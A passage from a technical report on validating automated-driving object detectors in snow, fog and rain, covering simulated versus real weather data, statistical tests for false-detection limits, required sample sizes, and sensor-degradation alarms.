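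In the ablation, removing the snow points raised AP by an average of 6.72% on WADS-3D and made almost no difference on CADC. The upward trend remained in both datasets. Falling snow therefore lowered AP on WADS-3D, but something else that increased with it raised AP by more.

The best candidate is the number of points on each car. The table shows how closely the average of each quantity followed snow intensity from bin to bin.

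| Dataset | Quantity | Correlation with snow intensity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADS-3D | Points per car | 0.820 | 0.004 |
| WADS-3D | Distance to the car | −0.282 | 0.43 |
| CADC | Points per car | 0.733 | 0.002 |
| CADC | Echo intensity on the car | 0.694 | 0.004 |

In a separate analysis of individual cars, the number of points was among the best predictors in both datasets of whether a detector would find a car. Snow intensity had almost no predictive value.

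The extra points were measured, but the explanation for them is conjecture. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes the cars larger and gives them a rough white surface that scatters the pulse in all directions, whereas smooth paint reflects much of it away. They cite their own controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered cars, which found more points and stronger echoes on the covered ones. This makes the mechanism credible, but the analysis includes no measure of how much snow lay on the cars in WADS-3D or CADC, so it can't show that the mechanism produced the trend.

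Differences between drives could also have produced it. Snowfall can last for hours, so the frames with the most snow may come from a few drives along particular streets, where parked cars happened to be close or unobstructed. Yang and Bos reject distance as the cause because its correlation with snow intensity isn't significant. But the p-values imply that WADS-3D had only ten bins, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4. The average distance can also stay the same while the number of returned points changes. One car at 20 m and another at 40 m average 30 m away, but together they return about 40% more points than two cars at 30 m.

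The finding is also limited in scope. WADS-3D has no clear-weather bin, so the study compares heavy snow with light snow rather than with clear air. It covers only cars, whose smooth metal surfaces can collect a thick layer of snow. Pedestrians have no such surfaces, and Yang and Bos leave smaller objects to future work.

### Simulated snow and real snow

Robo3D's snow simulation adds flakes to the air but puts no snow on the cars. If settled snow does strengthen the echoes from cars, the simulation reproduces only the harmful effect of snow.

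The ranking of detectors also differs between simulated and real snow. In Robo3D's simulated snow, the anchor-free version of Part-A² scored far higher than PointPillars, an anchor-based detector, which starts from boxes of preset sizes. In the real snow, Yang and Bos found that anchor-based detectors such as PointPillars outperformed the anchor-free Part-A². The two studies used different training and test scenes, so snow may not explain the whole reversal, but a developer who used the benchmark to choose a detector for winter could have picked the wrong one.

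Simulated snow can still help with training. In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) trained PV-RCNN on 4,000 scans at a time and tested it on real snow from CADC. The table gives its AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for cars and, as far as the paper states, at its standard thresholds for pedestrians.

| Training data | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, clear weather | 6.8 | 11.2 |
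| KITTI with simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 |
| Half clear KITTI, half real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 |
| Half simulated snow, half real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| Real snow from CADC | 47.9 | 41.6 |

Training on simulated snow closed about half the gap between training on clear scans and training on real snow. The same was true when the researchers started from nuScenes scans.

Snow doesn't account for the whole gap, because KITTI and CADC also differ in sensor, country and traffic. A detector trained on clear KITTI scans might score poorly on CADC even on a dry day, but the experiment didn't test this. The simulator also learns to reproduce the echo intensities of real target data, so it may have passed on traits of the CADC sensor as well as those of snow. The gain is good evidence that such training helps on this dataset, but it doesn't show that the error rate in simulated snow equals the error rate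 in real snow.

### Clear2Fog

Mohamed and Huang (2026) present Clear2Fog, a program that adds fog of a chosen visibility to camera images and LiDAR scans. They trained an image detector on about 270,000 images from Waymo Open in three versions: clear, with fog at 150 m visibility, and with a mixture from 50 to 300 m. They tested it on synthetic fog and on 1,140 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog. The scores are AP averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, where 1 is perfect.

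| Training images | Synthetic fog, 150 m visibility | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Fog at 150 m | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Fog from 50 to 300 m | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on synthetic fog raised the score in synthetic fog by 21% but slightly lowered it in real fog, so a developer who had only the synthetic test would have wrongly reported an improvement. All the real-fog scores are very low, partly because the images come from a different region and camera. A test on clear images from the same dataset would have shown how much of the drop was due to fog.

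Further training on real foggy images helped far more. A detector trained this way without synthetic fog scored 0.2553. Training on Clear2Fog images first lowered the score at the usual learning rate and raised it to at most 0.2610 at ten times that rate. The gain of 0.0117 that the paper highlights came from Multifog KITTI, an older synthetic dataset that the researchers used for comparison. These small gains are uncertain, because the researchers compared learning rates on the test images and reported the result without synthetic fog only at the usual rate. A smaller experiment with foggy KITTI images reached 0.2720, but its three runs varied by almost as much as the gain.

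The more realistic-looking images weren't more useful either. Twenty-two people compared Clear2Fog images with Multifog KITTI images and judged Clear2Fog more realistic in 93% of cases, but the detector improved no more with Clear2Fog than with Multifog KITTI.

None of these tests involved LiDAR. Mohamed and Huang include one foggy point cloud as an illustration but don't run a LiDAR detector, so their study can't show whether simulated LiDAR fog matches real fog. Hahner and colleagues still provide the better evidence. Their simulated fog improved PV-RCNN only slightly in real dense fog.

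Clear2Fog specifies its LiDAR fog more usefully than Robo3D. It calculates both extinction and backscatter from a single visibility V, so a developer can directly request fog with 180 m visibility. Its formula for backscatter is 0.046/V. If Robo3D uses the same units, the backscatter in its lightest fog corresponds to a visibility of about 6 m.

### Writing the weather into a requirement

A requirement should therefore state the weather in quantities measurable between the sensor and the target. For fog, this is visibility in metres, measured by a transmissometer at about the height of the LiDAR. For rain, it is the average rate along the beam and the sizes and fall speeds of the drops. "The detector must find a stationary car at 58 m in rain averaging 10 mm/h along the path" is testable on a rig or in natural rain, but a requirement that specifies only "heavy rain" or "level 3" isn't. According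 to Xia and colleagues, an ISO working group is developing test methods for perception sensors in adverse weather, which may provide standard ways to measure these quantities.

Describing snow conditions requires at least two quantities, the snowfall rate and the amount of snow on the target. A developer should test both clean and snow-covered cars in falling snow, because a car that has just left a garage has no layer of snow to strengthen its echo.

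The test record also has to include whatever else changes with the weather, such as location, traffic, distance and points per object. Suppose a detector finds 90% of nearby cars and 50% of distant ones in light snow, and 85% and 45% in heavy snow. If nearby cars make up 20% of the cars in the light-snow recordings and 80% in the heavy-snow recordings, the detector finds 58% of all cars in light snow and 77% in heavy snow. Its overall score rises by 19 percentage points even though it got worse at both distances, which comparing cars at the same distance would show.

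Comparing results by points per object needs more care than comparing them by distance, because weather changes the number of points. Fog makes a detector miss cars mainly by removing their points, so comparing only cars with equal numbers of points would leave out most of the harm from fog. The number of points helps explain why a detector missed a car, but the requirement should limit how often it misses cars at a given distance in the stated weather.

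## Statistical tests on recorded driving data

Developers who have recorded drives in real rain and labelled the cars in the recordings can check a performance target without trusting a simulator or a rain rig. But this data is only a sample, so they also have to know how much they can conclude from it. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, worked this out for a LiDAR car detector on the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. They asked whether a target that the detector meets in one condition, such as clear weather, is also met in another, such as rain. Both datasets were too small to answer this for a limit of 1% wrong detections.

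### Rejecting uncertain detections

The detector is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, which Patel and Jung trained from different random starting values. Each network proposes boxes for cars, and the software merges boxes that overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5. It keeps a merged detection only if at least three of the four networks contributed a box.

Disagreement between the four networks suggests that a detection may be wrong. Two indicators measure this disagreement. The spatial indicator is one minus the average IoU over pairs of the networks' boxes, so it is 0 when the boxes coincide. The existence indicator is one minus the average of the four confidence scores, where a network that misses the object scores 0. If three networks detect a car with confidences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 and the fourth misses it, the existence indicator is 1 − 2.2/4 = 0.45. The software rejects every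 detection whose indicator exceeds a threshold τ and passes the rest to the planner.

The performance target limits the wrong detections that get through. A detection counts as correct if it matches an annotated car with an IoU of at least 0.5. For each frame f,

a_f = accepted wrong detections / all accepted detections

and a_f is 0 if the software accepts nothing in that frame. The false acceptance proportion (FAP) is the average of a_f over all frames that contain a car detection in the given condition. The target is FAP ≤ α. Before computing any results, Patel and Jung fixed α at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, along with two looser exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

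They leave the vehicle manufacturer to derive α from the acceptance criterion. A 1% limit would be lenient for most purposes. With one accepted detection per frame and ten frames per second, it allows 360 wrong detections an hour, and even a 0.01% limit allows three or four. A tracker would discard many of these, but the gap between such limits and one unnecessary braking in 10,000 hours is very large.

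### Selecting a threshold with Learn then Test

Lowering the threshold removes more wrong detections but also more correct ones. If the developer tries 100 thresholds on the recordings and keeps the best, that threshold may have met the limit only by chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by testing, for each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis that its FAP is above α. The developer may use a threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis at a chosen error probability δ. Patel and Jung use δ = 5%.

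For n independent units with an average share Â no greater than α, the p-value is

p = min{ exp(−n × h(Â, α)), e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nÂ⌉) }

h(v, w) = v ln(v/w) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − w))

where Bin(n, α) is a binomial variable, e is 2.718 and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula requires no assumption about how the shares are distributed between 0 and 1, so it works for any network.

Testing many candidates gives bad thresholds many chances to pass. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, but this requires much stronger evidence for each one. Patel and Jung use fixed sequence testing, another option that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe. Patel and Jung start with the lowest threshold, which accepts the fewest detections, and move upwards until a candidate fails. They then use the last candidate that passed. This procedure can select a threshold that breaks the limit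 only if the first bad candidate in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

The guarantee holds only if the units are independent draws from the same distribution as the data the detector will process in use, with the same mix of distances, weather and places. A threshold selected on clear-weather data therefore has no guarantee in rain.

### Testing the threshold in another condition

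Patel and Jung's applicability test takes the threshold from one condition and applies it unchanged to separate recordings from another. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the FAP there, with 2.5% error probability at each end. There are three possible outcomes:

- The target is applicable if the whole interval is at or below the limit.
- It is not applicable if the whole interval is above the limit.
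- Its applicability is not determined if the interval contains the limit.

With a limit of 10%, for example, an interval from 4% to 8% means applicable, 13% to 21% means not applicable, and 7% to 14% means not determined.

If the target is not applicable in rain, the developer can select a separate threshold for rain, provided the vehicle can recognise rain while driving. A single threshold for all weather avoids this requirement but has to pass the selection in every condition. The manufacturer can also restrict the ODD or compensate elsewhere, for instance in the tracker. If the outcome is not determined, the developer has to record more data and treat the condition as unverified in the meantime.

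The error probability applies to each outcome separately, so a developer whose safety argument relies on several outcomes has to divide δ among them.

### The zero-failure bound

The developer can calculate the minimum amount of data before recording anything. The most favourable result is n independent units without a single accepted wrong detection. Suppose that the true FAP is just above α and that each unit is either entirely wrong or entirely clean. The probability that all n units are clean is then about (1 − α)ⁿ. A test that accepts the detector on this evidence is wrong with the same probability, so (1 − α)ⁿ must be no more than the permitted error probability δ′. Taking logarithms gives

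n ≥ ln(δ′) / ln(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − α) is negative. For α = 1%, selecting a threshold at δ′ = 5% requires ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up to 299 units, and testing it at δ′ = 2.5% requires 368.

| Limit on the FAP | Clean units to select a threshold | Clean units to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
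| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

Making the limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as much data, whereas halving the error probability from 5% to 2.5% increases the amount by less than a quarter. With 100 candidates and a limit of 1%, the bound gives a minimum for selection of 299 units under fixed sequence testing, compared with 757 if δ were divided equally among the candidates.

Real detectors need more than these minimums. If a single unit contains only wrong detections, the p-value formula requires about 570 units to select a threshold at the 1% limit. If the average share of wrong detections in the recordings is 0.5%, it requires roughly 1,800.

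If a developer records only the minimum, many good detectors will fail, as in the Annex C.2 road test. A detector with wrong detections in one sequence out of 200 has a 16% chance of getting through 368 sequences without any. Part of Annex C is based on a proposal by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), which accounts for this by calculating the smallest sample that gives a sufficiently good detector at least an 80% chance of passing.

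The bound does not apply to showing that a detector exceeds the limit, since a few units with many wrong detections can be enough to show this.

### Why frames don't count as independent units

The nuScenes validation set contains 6,019 labelled frames, far more than 299 + 368. But they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, with one labelled frame every half second. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same cars from nearly the same place, so if the detector mistakes a hedge for a car in one frame, it will probably do so in the next.

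Suppose that in 5% of scenes the only accepted detection in every frame is a hedge, and that all other scenes are clean, so the true FAP is 5%. A developer who tests 20 scenes has a 36% chance of seeing none of these hedge scenes, because 0.95²⁰ is 0.36. The developer would then have 800 clean frames, more than twice the 368 needed, and would wrongly conclude with a nominal 97.5% confidence that the FAP is below 1%. The real chance of this error is 36% instead of 2.5%.

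The safe choice is to count each recorded sequence as one unit and use the average of a_f over its frames. This discards some information, because 40 frames of a changing street do tell the developer more than one. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent frames is

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of frames, m is the number per scene and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same scene. With 40 frames per scene, the 6,019 frames are worth about 1,230 independent ones if ρ is 0.1 and about 290 if ρ is 0.5. Patel and Jung leave estimating this dependence to future work. Even 150 may be too many, since nuScenes cuts several scenes from one continuous drive, and these share the same day, vehicle and weather.

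When counted by sequence, nuScenes is too small for the 1% limit, because selecting a threshold alone takes 299 sequences. Patel and Jung divide the scenes into 68 for selecting thresholds and 67 for testing. Even if all 67 test scenes were clean, they would show only that the FAP is below about 5.4%. Each part contains nine to 12 daytime rain scenes, and 12 clean scenes would show only that the FAP in rain is below about 26%. KITTI's validation set has 45 drives, too few for any of the five limits.

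Other work still uses the number of frames as the sample size. *When Does Score Fusion Help?* certifies a LiDAR detector of unfamiliar objects using a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With n = 241,346 frames and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.25 percentage points. If those frames came from, say, 1,000 independent recordings and the frames within each were nearly identical, the margin would be 3.9 points.

### What the two datasets showed

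Patel and Jung tested transfers in both directions between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets. They used both indicators and five random splits of the data. No threshold passed the selection at the 0.1% or 0.01% limit, which left 240 outcomes at the three looser limits.

With frames counted as units, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, the transfer of the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI was the only one with the outcome "not applicable" in all five divisions. Two changes of distance were not applicable in some divisions, but no change of weather had that outcome in any division. At the 10% limit, thresholds moved from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain were not applicable in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. In the opposite directions, they were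 always applicable, so the main concern is a threshold set in easy conditions and used in harder ones.

When sequences were counted as the units, only five outcomes remained clear. All five were applicable outcomes on nuScenes at the 10% limit. The data did not show any threshold either meeting or breaking the 1% limit after a transfer.

The frame-level results are still useful as warnings. Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each sequence kept whole in either the selection or the test data, but still used frames as units. The "not applicable" outcomes that had appeared in at least four of the five divisions did so again, so they are unlikely to have come from near-identical frames in the selection and test data. This doesn't correct the confidence level, and neither does agreement between the divisions, because they all rearrange the same recordings.

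Where a transferred threshold met the 1% limit, its retention, meaning the share of correct detections that it accepted, was at most 29%. The transfer explains little of this loss, because thresholds selected in the condition itself had a median retention of at most 33%. The indicators could not separate correct from incorrect detections well enough at that limit. On nuScenes, only about 40% of annotated cars had a matching detection before the threshold was applied, so a retention of 29% would leave the planner with detections for roughly 12% of annotated cars.

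Under the definition of the FAP, a frame in which the software accepts nothing counts as 0, so a threshold that rejects almost everything always meets the limit. In one transfer from KITTI to nuScenes, retention was close to zero. An applicable outcome is therefore almost meaningless as evidence of safety unless retention is reported with it.

### More errors in rain with a higher AUROC

Researchers often judge an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the AUROC for four transfers whose outcome was "not applicable", and the share of wrong detections before the software applies the threshold.

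| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Wrong detections before the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.856, but the FAP at the threshold selected for a 10% FAP also rose, from 0.09 to 0.17. A developer who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the increase in FAP.

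The figures can be reconciled with a short calculation. In clear weather, 33% of all detections were wrong before the threshold and 12% of the accepted ones after it. The threshold therefore let through a wrong detection about 0.28 times as often as a correct one. If this ratio stays the same in rain, where 42% of detections were wrong, the share of wrong detections among those accepted becomes

0.42 × 0.28 / (0.42 × 0.28 + 0.58) ≈ 0.17

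which is the share that Patel and Jung measured. The indicator was as good at sorting detections as before, but it had more wrong ones to sort.

The FAP rose more steeply than this share because it gives every frame the same weight. Suppose the software accepts ten detections in one frame and one in another, and one of the 11 is wrong. The overall share is 9% whichever detection is wrong, but the average over frames is 5% if the wrong detection is in the frame with ten and 50% if it is in the frame with one. In rain, more of the wrong detections were in frames with few accepted detections.

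The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed for a different reason. The spatial indicator separated correct from wrong detections much better on KITTI, but all its values were lower there. The median for correct detections was 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes. The nuScenes threshold was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it doesn't measure such a shift. This comparison changed the sensor, the location and the trained detector all at once, so it provides little evidence about the effect of weather.

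The rain may not have caused the extra errors. Patel and Jung counted a scene as rainy if its description contained the word "rain", which doesn't distinguish a downpour from a wet road. There were only 24 rainy scenes, and they also had different streets and traffic.

### One detector, one object class and no limit on misses

The measurements cover only one architecture, PointPillars, one way of estimating uncertainty and one object class, cars, which are large and common. A pedestrian returns fewer points, so the networks may disagree about pedestrians even when the detections are correct, and a threshold would then reject more of those correct detections. Patel and Jung also trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual number of passes through the data, which may partly explain why those networks found so few of the cars. On KITTI, some detections counted as wrong may be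 real cars that nobody annotated.

The most important omission is a target for missed objects. Rejecting a correct detection hides a real car from the planner, which can be far more dangerous than braking for a car that isn't there. Patel and Jung acknowledge this and propose a second target, a minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planner. The same interval and zero-failure bound would apply. Showing that fewer than 1% of cars are missed would require the detector to find every car in at least 368 sequences, which seems out of reach for a detector that finds 40% of cars.

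Under both targets, a run of errors would still count the same as scattered errors. The developer would need to convert the frame-level results into the probability of a harmful sequence, and Salay and colleagues allow the formula for this to differ between conditions.

### CUBICS and the weight of each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, approach the same problem with Bayesian statistics. They divide the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and estimate the detector's reliability separately in each. They then combine the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. With r successes and s failures in a situation, and no prior preference, the estimated probability of success and the remaining uncertainty are

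E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

They tested this on a camera detector and the driving images of the BDD100K dataset, counting each annotated person as one trial.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
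| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall recall of 0.653 does not show the failure in fog because only 22 of nearly 25,000 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Adding up the weighted recalls for each situation gave the same 0.653, since the weights came from the same images, but the uncertainty was 21 times as large. Herd and colleagues rightly treat this larger uncertainty as more realistic. The average can still look acceptable while the detector misses three out of four people in one kind of weather, so the developer has to check the recall for each situation.

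Even with only 22 people, the formula gives a 95% range of roughly 10% to 44% for recall in fog at dawn or dusk, entirely below the overall figure. Herd and colleagues nevertheless place this situation among those where recall looks adequate and only the uncertainty is high. Judging by their own numbers, the detector also appears weak there. However, the range assumes that the 22 people are independent trials, and several may have been in the same image. Counting frames raises the same problem, and *CUBICS* lists the clustering of failures among its limitations.

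With very little data, the estimate depends mostly on the prior assumption. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates the recall at 0.33, mainly because it started from 0.5. Patel and Jung's test would be inconclusive here, which is safer if someone might copy the number into a risk calculation.

The method also depends on correct weather labels. If 1% of the people seen on clear days were mislabelled as seen in fog at dawn or dusk, about 42 people would be added to the original 22. The estimated recall in fog would double to 0.51, and by the formula above the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. The estimate would then be too high and too certain, although Herd and colleagues write that such errors don't produce overconfident results.

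But unlike the applicability test, CUBICS gives a running estimate that the developer can update with every drive, and it weights the detector's errors by how often the vehicle meets each situation.

### A separate threshold for each degradation

*Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate confidence threshold for each simulated degradation instead of reusing one threshold across conditions. It chooses the threshold that keeps the most boxes while no more than 20% of them are wrong. If no threshold meets that limit, the vehicle should reject all LiDAR detections and fall back on other sensors or slow down.

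They applied this to the detector SECOND on KITTI. With 10 cm of random noise added to the coordinates, the detector could keep only 7.5% of its boxes. A filter that averages each point with its neighbours raised this to 13.7%. With 10% stray points, filtering raised the share from 13.2% to 15.9%. When they shifted the whole point cloud forward by 0.5 m, no threshold met the limit, with or without the filter.

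The last result depends partly on the IoU rule, which can reject boxes accurate enough for braking, as in the earlier example. Shifting an otherwise perfect box by 0.5 m along the length of a 4 m car reduces its IoU to 0.78, close to the required 0.7. A sideways error of the same size would matter much more for a pedestrian 0.5 m wide.

Setting a separate threshold for each degradation seems a natural way to address Patel and Jung's "not applicable" outcomes, but the evidence for each threshold is weaker. The researchers divided individual boxes at random between calibration and testing, so boxes from the same frame could end up in both. They acknowledge that this may make the results slightly optimistic and that their thresholds have no finite-sample guarantee. The vehicle would also need to identify which degradation is present. When they mixed several unknown degradations, a distance-adjusted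 version of the filter raised the share of boxes kept from 8.0% to 9.6%, but the detector's mean AP fell from 42 to 31.

### Shortening the test without weakening it

The required numbers are so large that developers have good reason to look for shortcuts. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and found that none could fully replace it. Several of the ten also apply to recorded sequences.

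After a software change, the developer can run the new network on old sensor data instead of driving again, if the sensor and its mounting are unchanged. However, a team that keeps retraining until the network passes on the same test sequences loses the statistical guarantee. If ten versions each have a 2.5% chance of passing when they should fail, the chance that at least one does so can reach 25%.

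Patel and Jung recommend recording more units when the test is inconclusive, but the earlier objection to extending a failed road test applies here too. The developer should plan the second attempt from the start. If each of the two attempts has an error probability of 1.25%, the first needs at least 437 clean sequences, instead of the 368 needed for a single attempt. Betschinske and colleagues discuss sequential tests, which let the developer check the results continuously, but the error guarantee holds only if both hypotheses being compared are at least as strict as the acceptance criterion.

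Bayesian methods can shorten a test by including earlier knowledge, for example from a previous vehicle. The danger is that the choice of prior shortens the test without any new evidence. In the earlier example of a 30,000-hour road test, switching from a flat prior to Jeffreys' prior, a common default that favours low failure rates, would cut the requirement to about 19,200 hours. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to turn past experience into a prior.

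Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates from near misses. For a LiDAR detector, the developer could record how much braking distance remained each time the detector first found an obstacle, then fit a statistical model to the smallest values and estimate how often the distance would reach zero. Earlier studies used this method to obtain plausible collision rates from much less driving than counting collisions would require. The estimate depends heavily on how the developer measures near misses, and a model fitted to near misses in clear weather would not describe those in fog.

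### Recording rare conditions more often than they occur

If the developer records driving in its natural proportions, the test will contain little or no rare weather. Suppose fog makes up 0.5% of driving and the developer can test at most 1,000 independent sequences. The table shows the tightest bounds the developer could prove if there were no wrong detections and each bound had a 2.5% error probability.

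| Recording plan | Clear sequences | Fog sequences | FAP in clear air is below | FAP in fog is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 995 | 5 | 0.37% | 52% |
| Half in fog | 500 | 500 | 0.74% | 0.74% |

Under the first plan, the developer could claim that the average over all driving is below 0.995 × 0.37% + 0.005 × 52%, or about 0.63%. That would satisfy a 1% limit even though the detector could be wrong half the time in fog. The second plan supports the 1% limit in both conditions with the same number of sequences.

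Over-recording fog distorts the overall average, so the developer weights each condition's FAP by its share of operation, as in the sum by Salay and colleagues. Suppose that the FAP is 0.5% in clear air and 8% in fog. The plain average over the second set of recordings is 4.25%, which greatly overstates the average in operation of 0.995 × 0.5% + 0.005 × 8%, or about 0.54%. The developer needs the weighted figure for the vehicle's risk calculation, but also needs the separate figures to decide whether the vehicle may drive in fog, because the weighted figure hides the high FAP there.

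The general form of this correction is importance sampling, which weights each observation by its probability in normal driving divided by its probability in the test. Here each fog sequence has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01 and each clear one 0.995/0.5 = 1.99. Betschinske and colleagues suggest using it for test routes chosen to be especially demanding, but found no study that had done so in field tests. Such a route differs from normal driving in many ways at once, including its bends, traffic, lighting and road surface, and the developer would have to know how common each combination is.

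Weather is easier to handle because a few categories may be enough, but the weights can't correct for unrepresentative recordings within a category. If all 500 fog sequences come from one week on one motorway, they represent only the fog there that week, so the developer has to spread the recordings over many days and places. Selecting and testing a threshold at the 1% limit requires 667 sequences. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of footage, so most of the effort goes into finding 667 sufficiently different occasions.

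The developer can sometimes check a limit on the average FAP without weights. If the detector meets the limit in every weather condition, it also meets it for any mixture of them, however common fog is. This doesn't work for distance, because one frame can contain both near and far cars. The risk calculation also still needs weights, because the number of injuries depends on how often the vehicle drives in fog.

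## Evidence from vehicles in operation

The earlier fog calculations assumed that the vehicle detects when its LiDAR is impaired and responds. It can respond to an alarm by cleaning the sensor, slowing down, relying more on other sensors, handing over to a driver or stopping. The vehicle should need much less evidence to wash the sensor window than to stop, because a needless wash only wastes some fluid, while a needless stop can leave the car standing on a motorway.

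The risk that remains depends on both late and false alarms:

risk per hour = r_d × p_late × q_d + r_f × q_f

Here r_d is how often dangerous degradation occurs, p_late is the probability that the alarm comes too late or not at all, and q_d is the probability of a severe injury in that case. False alarms occur at rate r_f, and each causes a severe injury with probability q_f.

Suppose a vehicle meets dangerous fog once in 200 hours, the alarm comes too late in 1% of those cases, and one late alarm in 1,000 leads to a severe injury. Late alarms then cause 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour. If the vehicle also brakes for a false alarm once in 100 hours, and one such braking in 100,000 causes a severe injury, false alarms add 10⁻⁷ per hour. A less sensitive alarm might cut false alarms to a tenth but triple the late ones. The total would then rise slightly, from 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per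 hour. These numbers are invented, but a developer needs real ones to set the alarm threshold.

### Detecting degradation from the LiDAR's own data

An alarm can use the point cloud itself, but a low point count may only mean that the road is empty. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 cues. Six describe the number and density of the points. The others include the brightness of the echoes, the age of the latest scan, the robot's rotation and the disagreement between LiDAR and radar position estimates.

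A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct sequences of these cues, using only recordings in clear air. If it later reconstructs a sequence badly, the sequence is unlike anything in its training data. When the error, averaged over the latest 50 values, exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors in clear air, the system raises the alarm and takes its position from radar instead of LiDAR. This method needs no labelled examples of smoke or dust, which is an advantage because nobody can collect examples of every degradation.

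The researchers tested the system on a ground robot in two tunnels, each with clear air and with dense artificial smoke. In one smoky tunnel, the system switched to radar after 78 s, 52 s before the LiDAR stopped delivering scans. The position calculated from LiDAR eventually drifted, and its average error against the combined estimate was about 18 km. Without the six cues for number and density, the system switched only 5 s before the scans stopped.

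Nobody independently measured when the LiDAR became unreliable, so the 52 s could include time when it still worked. There was also no independent record of the robot's position in the tunnels. In smoke, the researchers used the radar estimate as the reference, but the combined system was using radar about 72% of the time, so its average difference of 1.1 m from that reference does not measure accuracy.

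There is little evidence about false alarms either. The system did not switch needlessly in clear air, but the network had been trained on data from one of the two tunnels, so only one run was new to it. The threshold is set so that about 1% of the unsmoothed errors from clear-air training exceed it. At five scans per second, that would be about 180 an hour, so the system depends on averaging to suppress them.

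Averaging also delays the alarm. If the error jumps from near zero to twice the threshold, the average takes about 25 scans, or 5 s, to reach the threshold. A car at 80 km/h travels 111 m in that time, almost twice the 58 m it needs to stop in the earlier example. A road vehicle would need faster scans, a shorter average or a separate alarm for sudden changes.

The autoencoder cannot detect a complete loss of signal because it calculates an error only when a new scan arrives. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore add a rule that declares the LiDAR unavailable if the latest scan is more than 1.5 s old. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of which mechanism worked in the other smoky tunnel. In one, the system switched at about 35 s, well before the scans stopped at about 90 s. In the other, the switch is attributed to the 1.5-second rule, which could have acted only after the scans stopped.

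### Cleaning the sensor and slowing down

To decide whether to wash the sensor window, the vehicle has to distinguish dirt from weather, which leave different gaps in the point cloud. Washing also tests for dirt, because the missing points come back if the window was dirty. If they don't, the vehicle needs another response. A false alarm wastes fluid and may briefly disturb the sensor's view, but a late alarm leaves a whole sector blind.

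Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the manual for its automated driving system, describes a heated LiDAR with an automatic cleaning unit. Drive Pilot will not activate without enough washer fluid. This partly closes the gap left when one team assumes that the washer works, but a full tank doesn't show that the jet can remove wet clay. Mercedes-Benz tells owners to remove heavier dirt by hand.

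The same manual shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a dirty-sensor warning. The warning can result from dirt or damage on the radar or LiDAR, heavy rain or snow, or a long drive without other traffic, for instance in a desert. In the last case, it is a false alarm about dirt. A sensor may receive few echoes because it is blocked or because nothing is in front of it.

Setting a safe speed requires a timely estimate of the detector's remaining range. A car that enters a fog bank at 80 km/h and should slow to 60 km/h travels 111 m during a 5 s delay, then another 54 m while slowing at 2 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² shortens the second distance to 18 m but gives the driver behind less time to react. Slowing unnecessarily also creates a risk of being hit from behind, with no safety benefit in return.

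### Relying more on other sensors

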